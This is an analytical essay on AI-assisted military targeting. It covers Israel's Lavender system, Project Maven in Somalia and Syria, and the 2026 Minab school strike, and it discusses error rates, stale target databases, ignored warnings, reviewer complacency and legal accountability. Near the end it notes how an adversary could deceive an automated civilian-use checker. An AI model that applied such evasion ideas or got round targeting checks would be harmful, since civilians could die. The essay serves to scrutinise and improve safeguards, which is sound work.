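Nobody has reported a similar check on a list that people made, so even an exact error rate wouldn't show whether people do better. Before the war, analysts researched senior commanders one at a time, which is a different job from finding tens of thousands of junior fighters. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is an internal audit that found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer, according to two of the NZ Herald article's sources. Misreading Arabic slang could affect many targets, but the audit covered only one part of the process.

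### How long people took to approve a target

B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mostly checking that the voice on the phone was a man's, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not catch the mistake when Lavender had wrongly marked a civilian man.

Other units vetted targets more thoroughly. The Washington Post's sources said that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. They also said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one when the war began, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation that drew on accounts from more than 100 soldiers and officials, reports similar variation in vetting. Some officers confirmed that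 a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three said that a listing in Lavender was enough in their units.

The IDF responds that its directives require an analyst to examine every target independently, and that superiors would have overruled anyone who relied on Lavender alone. There may be truth in both the officers' account and the army's, since a tired unit can ignore a strict order. But the army hasn't released the records that would show how often this happened.

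### Separating the software from the rules

Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack that killed up to 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli command began allowing mid-ranking officers to strike the lowest-ranking fighters and endanger up to 20 civilians per strike. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had often expected no civilian deaths from a strike, sometimes accepted up to five, and rarely ten or more. +972 Magazine's sources gave limits of 15 and 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative, and said the army had several times accepted more than 100 to kill a senior commander. The military acknowledges that its rules changed but says it obeyed the law and assessed each strike individually. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat.

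The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, shows how much the rules could matter. In 2014 the air force telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before destroying it, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing the house where he was visiting his family, and the attack killed him and 20 relatives, including a two-month-old baby. The army identified him correctly both times, and in 2023 it used a precision-guided bomb, so better identification would not have prevented the deaths.

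Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 men, of whom 900 are fighters and 100 are civilians, and the air force bombs each man at home, killing him and ten civilian relatives. The strikes on fighters kill 9,000 civilians, and the mistaken strikes kill another 1,100. Software that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would prevent those 1,100 deaths, but a properly applied limit of five civilian deaths per strike would prevent all 10,100, because it would rule out every strike.

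The software mattered because an army needs the addresses of 1,000 homes before it can bomb them. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value within weeks. In 2023 officers again used up much of the pre-war target bank within days, and the automated systems helped them refill it. The table uses invented numbers to show how the effects of the two changes multiply.

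| | Strict rules: 1 civilian death per strike | Loose rules: 10 civilian deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets, found by hand | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| 1,000 targets, found with AI | 1,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths |

Either change alone adds 900 deaths, while both together add 9,900. Once both have been made, reversing either one would prevent 9,000 deaths. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the deaths between AI and the rules.

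The table is also based on the assumption that the army would have stopped at 100 targets without AI, which is uncertain. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026), a Turkish summary of a new +972 investigation, describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the campaign. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets hit, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Told that these were the approved targets, he replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings flattened. Leaders with that attitude might have ordered heavy bombing even without AI. By the military's count, about half the targets in the first five days were "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. One officer called Lavender's junior suspects "garbage targets" but still thought bombing them was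 more ethical than bombing towers for deterrence.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, the investigation that Anadolu summarised, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI sped up mass bombardment and made it look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If so, AI may have made it easier for commanders and military lawyers to approve thousands of strikes by supplying a named target for each. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis that found Lavender in breach of humanitarian law.

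### Counting the people in a building

A limit on civilian deaths protects people only if officers have a good idea of who is inside the target building. Kingsley describes a crude model that the army often used to estimate this. The model divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate how many residents remained in each, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If a quarter of a neighbourhood's people remained, a house with 16 pre-war residents would count as holding four.

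The Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City had 16 residents before the war. On 16 November 2023, 52 people were inside because relatives had moved in while the neighbourhood emptied. The phone network had failed several hours before the strike. The army was aiming at a tunnel, and the strike killed at least 42 people, according to the surviving brothers. If the army had estimated four civilian deaths, the strike would have been allowed even under a limit of five.

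This formula's failure shows what happens without feedback, but it is not evidence against machine learning, because the formula needs no AI. Eleven officers said the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even in its reviews after strikes, which made it almost impossible to judge how accurate the formula was. American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the formula from November, and Israeli air force analysts asked for more drone surveillance.

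The civilian share of deaths across the whole war is also disputed. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database implied that 83 percent of Gaza's dead were civilians. According to Israel Hayom (2025), an Israeli newspaper that rejects this reading, the database named 47,653 operatives and recorded about 8,900 of them as certainly or probably killed, when the total death toll was roughly 53,000. The 83 percent figure counts everyone else who died as a civilian, including any fighter who wasn't on the list or whose death nobody had confirmed. If the army had killed 15,000 fighters, the civilian share would be 72 percent. Neither percentage can show how AI affected civilian deaths, because both cover every kind of attack.

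### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, its image recognition reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the London-based conflict monitor Airwars, compares strikes in Somalia before and after that date. The Intercept published it jointly as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the numbers. The table adds deaths per strike, calculated from those numbers.

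| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because US forces struck more often. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so occurred because each strike killed more people on average.

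That second change could easily be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four.

The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this replaced the near-certainty standard with the looser rules used in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. The Intercept (2019) reported that strikes also needed less vetting by other agencies. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve them, and private contractors played a larger part. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm.

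But the rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the period after December 2017 would better separate the effect of the software from that of the rules. Those months might have too few strikes for a firm answer, but a monthly breakdown would at least show whether the rise began after the rules changed or after Maven arrived.

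The casualty counts are also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars estimated 71 to 139 civilians had been killed in Somalia since 2007, while US Africa Command admitted to two. Airwars' new minimum is 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars has evidently raised its estimate. A comparison based on the military's count would show almost no harm in either period.

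Finally, the Pentagon has not disclosed which of the 153 strikes used AI. If Maven influenced only ten of them, it can hardly explain the rise. Shabibi acknowledges that this secrecy prevents significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm. He also writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair objection to claims that it did, but the same data also don't show that Maven made targeting worse.

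Manson's account raises some concern about how carefully the military introduced the software. Early Maven models did badly in unfamiliar terrain, with accuracy at times below 10 percent. This may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the first models on drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes carried less operational risk there.

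### The strike at Barisha

No comparison exists of strikes in Syria before and after Maven, but Maven's part in one strike is known. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was driving home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

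Barakat told NPR that the three were civilians. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, which it opened after NPR investigated. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy. The error would then have come in the next step, when someone had to judge whether the people inside were a threat because their vehicle was moving near a raid.

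Without the software, the helicopters would probably not have attacked the vehicle, since nobody had noticed it. A more sensitive detector therefore exposed more people to a hurried human judgment. It could also have saved lives if the vehicle had carried armed men, who might otherwise have reached the raiding party unseen. To know which effect is larger, someone would have to find out who was in every vehicle that Maven detected in such raids.

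### The case that AI can reduce harm

The best argument for using AI is how badly people choose targets in a war. B., who described himself as a rubber stamp for Lavender, also defended it. Everyone around him had lost someone on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Revenge doesn't motivate a program, and it applies the same threshold at any hour. But people chose the threshold, and B. said they lowered it when their superiors shouted for more targets.

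AI could also make careful checks fast enough to do before every strike. For important targets, Israeli officers sometimes hacked a phone to hear who was in the room, or traced the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. They rarely had time for this when the suspect was junior. Software that traced the phones in a minute could warn them that a house was full, and image recognition could count the people entering it on drone video. The Israeli military already has an app called Map It, which estimates potential civilian casualties in an evacuated area in real time. Under strict rules, better warnings would probably save lives.

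The evidence offered for such benefits is thin. The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools "have minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", but gave no figures for either. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but it also gave no data. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argues that finding enemy forces faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. His argument is plausible, but the war in Gaza was in its fifteenth month when the Post published his remark, and nobody can know how long it would have lasted without AI.

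Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who wants Western armies to adopt AI, told the Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but, in his view, not its quality. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, accepts that AI could refine targeting but concludes that Israel has used it more for speed than for accuracy. These judgments fit the officers' accounts better than the army's claim does, but they do not show that people without AI would have chosen better targets under the same orders and pressure.

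Armies could settle much of this from their own records. Researchers would need about 680 strikes with AI and 680 similar ones without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between harm in one strike in seven and harm in one in five. Israel said it had hit 15,000 targets in Gaza by the war's 35th day, so finding enough strikes with AI should be easy. Finding similar strikes without it may be harder, and someone would have to establish who died in each strike. The Pentagon has been reducing its capacity for that work. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department has cut key civilian protection staff and scrapped a database of records.

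## The Minab school strike as a test of the concepts

One American strike has been studied much more closely than those in Somalia and Syria. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Journalists, weapons experts and a United Nations mission have examined the attack. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but had not published the results by late October.

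### How a naval building became a school

The school building used to be part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, reports that in those years the watchtowers were also removed and the school gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink decoration on its walls. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The IRGC navy kept using other buildings on the block, and those remained lawful targets.

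American records of the site were out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official database from which US commands develop targets. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes how an analyst noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but in February 2026 the database still listed it as a military facility.

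The Minab entry was probably not a rare lapse. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and in the mid-2010s some American target data for Syria were 10 or even 20 years old. By 2020, the GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system. The Defense Intelligence Agency plans to replace MIDB with a more automated database, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the changeover is years behind schedule.

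The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, mentions a 2018 satellite image that already showed a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, even the old imagery showed a school. In that case, having someone examine it and ask what the building was for would have helped more than obtaining a newer photograph.

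Officers at US Central Command reportedly produced the coordinates for the strike from the agency's data without comparing it with current images. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also sent them for formal vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip formal vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

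### The attack and the death toll

American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9.45 a.m. local time. According to Amnesty International (2026), the provincial governor said that the school was hit an hour later, while the UN mission puts the attack between 10.30 and 11.30. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's report, which describes two hits on the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. Just Security's earlier account describes three missiles and says the principal gathered the children in a prayer room and telephoned their parents before the second one struck. The interval between hits matters because somebody watching after the first explosion might have been able to call off the rest.

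The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Human Rights Watch (2026) found at least eight impact sites on a satellite image from 4 March. Some of the hits were on the centre of the school, and the mission concluded that the building "was the intended point of impact". The missile therefore worked properly and was programmed correctly to hit its intended target.

Counts of the dead differ, partly because most of them are based on figures from Iranian officials. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives both the local prosecutor's figures and the U.N. investigators' own. Airwars (2026) made a separate assessment, and *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) repeats an early number from Iranian state media.

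| Source of the count | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers |
| UN mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars | at least 157, with at least 95 wounded |
| Just Security, in March | at least 165 |
| Iranian state media, in March | at least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as cited in July | 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 |

The prosecutor's list also includes seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. The list adds up to 155, one short of his total. Outside investigators have reached figures close to his, so a toll of about 157 now looks more reliable than the higher ones from state media.

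### What is established and what anonymous officials say

The physical facts are fairly well established. Satellite images show that the school was separate from the base, and weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to use in the war. On 19 May Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it, and said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. An unnamed official said in an Associated Press reconstruction, published in July by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported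 that some members of Congress wanted the inquiry's results made public.

The explanation of how it happened is much less certain, because it comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished inquiry. Several news reports agree, but they may not be independent. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times with the story of the 2019 note but says the Defense Intelligence Agency was replying to Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times may have carried Bloomberg's article. CNN's sources give some further support. One said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school, but that the findings never reached the database.

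Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed over the months. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role. According to Just Security, officials also thought an AI mapping tool was unlikely to have caused the error. At that stage, the accepted cause was outdated intelligence.

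Bloomberg reported in September that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, alongside outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Vedomosti's *в США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a Russian summary, describes the same chain of errors. According to Erfan, the order for a very large assault came in the last days of February, and Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, is stronger than the finding, which lists AI as one of several causes.

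"Humans are to blame" and "staff relied too much on Maven" can both be true, since relying on a program for a job it doesn't do is a human mistake. CNN's sources, who describe warnings that officials ignored, are harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's, who describe a warning that never came. They may be talking about different programs, or about one program that warned that the entry was old but did not detect that it conflicted with the satellite images. The army needs a rule about who may dismiss warnings if staff dismissed them, or software that produces a warning if none appeared.

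Reports also conflict on whether Maven proposed the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not independently select targets, and the Washington Post's sources said in March that the school was on a US target list. All of this could be accurate, because a platform that ranks existing database entries can recommend a building it didn't discover. David Petraeus, a retired general, is very likely right that a person made the final decision, but a person makes the final decision in nearly every American strike, good or bad.

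Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a reasonable description of who does what, because a software company can't know that a naval building in Minab has become a school. But it makes it look worse that some officers reportedly expected the platform to check the intelligence, when the company thought the officers were doing so.

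### The people who might have checked

In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analysing the risks to them. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) quotes current and former officials who think the policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the following year. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and that cuts of about 90 percent across the department left fewer than 20 staff. According to Bloomberg's sources, no civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike.

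Ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets on the day, since each would have had about seven minutes per target in a 12-hour shift. But they could have done it beforehand. Over 20 eight-hour working days, a team of ten would have had 96 minutes for each target, while the one person left would have had less than ten. An hour and a half is enough time to find a school's website, though these are rough estimates and such teams had other duties.

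The shortage of targeting staff began before the cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

### Which safeguards would have stopped the strike

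If the school reached the target list through its database entry, a more accurate model would probably have made no difference. Image recognition could have labelled every vehicle on the base correctly, and a ranking program could have read the entry without error. Testers would count both results as correct. They might even use the official database as the answer key, and would then mark a model wrong for recognising the school. A program with a different task, such as estimating from a recent image whether a building is in civilian use, might well have helped. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Central Command was using one on its target list before the strike.

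If Maven had explained its recommendation faithfully, the officer might have read that the official database listed an IRGC naval facility at those coordinates, which would have been true and reassuring. A counterfactual explanation would have been more useful, because an officer who learned that the recommendation depended on one old entry would have known what to check. Someone would still have had to look at an image of the site to see whether the entry was correct.

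Provenance would have given the officer the relevant dates: a classification from before the fence went up, an image from about 2019, and whatever date the last reviewer left. These are much closer to what the officer needed. But if CNN's sources are right, staff already had warnings about old data and went ahead. Hundreds of other entries may have carried the same warning that day, in which case the one on the school would not have stood out. The provenance record would also have left out the most valuable document, the analyst's note, because it was in a system not connected to the database.

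To catch the error, a second reviewer would have needed information that wasn't in the file. Just Security makes this point about military lawyers, who take part in each stage of the process but would not have found the error in a legal review of the agency's old classification. Several earlier reviews of the building evidently didn't catch it either. An imagery analyst with a recent picture would very probably have recognised the playground, and so would a civilian-harm specialist who looked the place up online. Formal vetting might have provided such an analyst, since the imagery agency votes on each file, but only if its staff examined the building and didn't just confirm its coordinates.

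A block on out-of-date entries is the safeguard most likely to have worked, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem. The Joint Staff's standards already required staff to recheck a site's images every five years, or before operations in a crisis. Software could have enforced this by withholding coordinates for any building with older images.

The block's clock should run from the date of the newest image that an analyst has examined for signs of civilian use. If it restarted whenever someone opened or saved an entry, the repeated reviews at Minab would have made the entry look current. If any officer could cancel the block with a click, it would become another warning that officers ignore. An army could instead require a senior officer to sign for every exception, which would allow for emergencies and record who approved each one.

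Critics could fairly object that blocks delay strikes on real targets. Suppose 300 of 1,000 entries have expired and an analyst needs 20 minutes for each to check a recent image and search for the building online. That is 100 hours, or ten hours for ten analysts. A country that chooses when to start a war can make time for these checks. The delay would be much harder to accept for a rocket launcher that is about to fire, but staff would normally find a launcher through a fresh sighting, which the block would let through.

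### Assurance of the data and the procedure

Most of these safeguards have little to do with model performance. Even an excellent assurance case could have missed the problem if it covered only Maven's software, because the software may have worked exactly as its developers intended.

Outdated data can produce far more wrong targets than the model does. Suppose that one in 500 military buildings passes into civilian use each year. After ten years without a recheck, the chance that an entry is still right is 0.998 to the tenth power, or about 98 percent, so a list of 1,000 such entries would include about 20 civilian buildings. If the model adds one mistake, the total is about 21 wrong targets. Making the model ten times more reliable would reduce that total to about 20, while checking each entry every year would reduce it to three at most. The rate of one in 500 is invented. No army has published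 a real one, which is a gap in the assurance.

An army could make claims about its data in the same form as claims about a model. It might claim, for instance, that every fixed target on a list has an image less than 30 days old and that an analyst has examined the image for signs of civilian use. An auditor could test this by drawing 300 entries at random. If all of them met both conditions, the share of the list that didn't would be below 1 percent, by the same rule of three used for models. The auditor would also have to check some of the analysts' conclusions, because a recent image helps only if someone has examined it properly.

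Claims about procedure need their own evidence. The claim that no target goes forward with an unresolved warning is easy to test, because the platform can log every warning and what happened to it. The army should also run the test at wartime speed, because staff who resolve every warning in a quiet exercise may behave differently when they have 1,000 targets to finish by morning. CNN's sources describe that kind of pressure.

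Mistakes of this sort can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and an August 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. This history supports her view that the institution is to blame. The software still matters, because a staff that prepares ten times as many targets from the same old entries will prepare ten times as many wrong ones. A platform that passes on an old classification can also make it seem better supported by analysis than it is, according to Just Security.

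### What lawyers have concluded

Within about a week of the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) called it unlawful and asked for a war-crimes investigation. Just Security's analysis agrees that it was unlawful. The law required the attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and a fixed building visible in public satellite images was about as easy to verify as a target can be. The American reading of the law allows for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Just Security accepts that this mistake may have been sincere but doubts that it was reasonable.

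The same analysis does not call the strike a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge for the crime of attacking civilian objects, and nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. The United States also isn't a party to the treaty. Dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, is a more realistic charge, according to the analysis. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty to update or verify the data, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it, but not that anyone intended to hit a school.

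Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the UN mission went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission considered the failure to update the databases and confirm the target reckless rather than merely negligent because, in its view, the attackers were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Amnesty International had earlier said that a failure to take precautions such as warning civilians would amount to recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the United States did not help the mission, leaving three of its letters unanswered. American officials have said that their operations follow the law of armed conflict.

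Much of the disagreement is about what the attackers knew. Just Security wrote that it would be hard to hold commanders responsible without evidence that they had specific warnings about the building. Four months later, CNN reported that alerts had been ignored. That report doesn't settle the matter, because a general warning that an entry is old is not a warning that the building is a school. But an officer who dismisses hundreds of such warnings knows that some of the entries are probably wrong, even without knowing which, and this arguably amounts to awareness of a substantial risk. Displaying the age of the evidence therefore has a legal effect as well as a practical one, because an officer who has seen the date can't easily claim not to have known it.

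If the crew had programmed the later missiles in advance and nobody checked the result of the first hit, the attackers may also have failed in their duty of constant care for civilians. Better identification software would not have helped, but a drone over the school might have.

### Central Command's changes and the assurance they need

Central Command has responded partly with more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to the Maven platform since the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command has also added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets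 before a strike. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want targets checked automatically against services such as Google Maps. Such a check would probably have raised doubts about the Minab target.

The dangerous error for a checking program like this is to miss a school. That risk depends on how well it recognises schools like the one in Minab, which have a military past and military neighbours. A program might recognise 99 percent of ordinary schools and still miss many of these. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100 of them, testers would need to run it on about 300 schools in converted military buildings without a single miss. They could find some on closed bases in friendly countries, but a former barracks in Germany may not look much like one in Iran.

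False alarms matter too, because staff stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are actually civilian, and that the checker catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It will raise about 54 alarms, and only four or five will be right. At half an hour per alarm, analysts would need about 27 hours to review them, which a command can spare. If the checker wrongly flagged 40 percent of the rest instead, it would raise about 400 alarms, and the staff would soon be back where CNN's sources say they were in February.

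The checker could also make people less careful. Suppose that reviewers working without it would find three of the five civilian buildings and miss two. If they come to examine only the targets it flags, they will miss every building that it misses. On average, that would be half a building for a checker that catches 90 percent, but three for one that catches 40 percent, which is worse than having no checker. Central Command would therefore need to know how many mistakes its reviewers found before, and whether they still examine targets that are not flagged. Some of its staff reportedly took the absence of a warning from Maven about Minab as a sign that the intelligence was sound, at a time when Palantir did not regard such checking as its job. Now that the platform does check, the absence of a warning will be more persuasive.

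The independence of the checker's sources matters at least as much as its miss rate. A checker that compares a database entry with a summary based on the same entry will find no inconsistency, so it needs recent images, public maps or school records that nobody drew from the database. An enemy could deceive a checker that uses public information, for example by painting a playground on the roof of an arms store or registering a barracks online as a school. That risk is a good reason to send alarms to an analyst instead of letting the software remove targets by itself, but not to ignore the alarms, because the law presumes that a school is civilian if there is doubt.

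Testers could try the whole arrangement on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, and on similar files that the developers have never seen. The Minab file alone would prove little, because the developers built the new functions with that case in mind. The trial should cover every step up to the removal of a target from the list, so that it also measures whether analysts act on the alarm.

Maven can't correct outdated entries in the official database, according to the Pentagon officials in Bloomberg's report. An analyst may agree with an alarm and take a building off one list, while the old entry remains in the database for the next command that uses it. Someone with access to the database has to correct it, and the army has to check that the correction reaches every list. The analyst's note about Minab had not reached strike planners after more than six years. A simple test would be to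 enter a harmless dummy correction in one of the unconnected tools and measure how long it takes to appear in a strike planner's file.

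## Who can demand proof: rules, records and responsibility

Central Command could run that dummy-correction test this week, but hardly anyone outside the Pentagon could make it do so. The same goes for error rates, review times and the age of target records. In the United States, the power to ask for such evidence is spread roughly like this:

| Who | Before use | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Can hold a target until staff produce more evidence | Can order an inquiry |
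| Military lawyers | Can ask for test results when they review a new weapon | Can advise an inquiry |
| Pentagon's operational testing office | Can require tests of the programmes it oversees | Can call for new tests |
| Congress | Can demand briefings and withhold money | Can hold hearings and issue subpoenas |
| Courts | Almost never involved | Can try service members, but rarely hear victims' claims |
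| Families and UN investigators | No access | Can ask, but can't compel an answer |

People harmed by a strike have the least power to obtain proof that the target was legitimate, though they have the strongest reason to want it. In 1998 American missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which officials linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied the links and sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, ruling that the decision to attack was a political question judges can't review. No AI was involved, but if AI helped select a furniture warehouse that was wrongly bombed, the owner's suit would probably be dismissed for the same reason. Rules that apply before a strike therefore have to require most of the proof.

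### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the main international rule of this kind. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the treaty, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

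For a missile, the reviewers ask whether it can hit a particular military target and whether it causes needless suffering. They can answer from test firings. But the treaty sets no standard of evidence, and a state doesn't have to show the review to anyone.

Targeting software can escape legal review because it isn't obviously a weapon. A bomb that hits a warehouse passed its review years ago, while the program that proposed the warehouse as a target only handles information. A government could reasonably argue that it doesn't review maps or binoculars either. But the review requirement also covers a new "means or method" of warfare. An army that takes 1,000 targets a day from a ranked list is arguably using a new method, and Assaad and Dorsey already class decision support systems as weapon systems.

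The second reading seems better, because the software affects who dies at least as much as the choice of bomb does. But a review would be a limited safeguard. Almost any targeting program has some lawful use, so the likely result is approval with conditions, such as "only with images less than a week old". Somebody then has to check that staff keep to the conditions. A new model or a neglected database can also invalidate a review's conclusions within months.

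### Directive 3000.09

According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons normally requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A similar group must approve it again before troops use it. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

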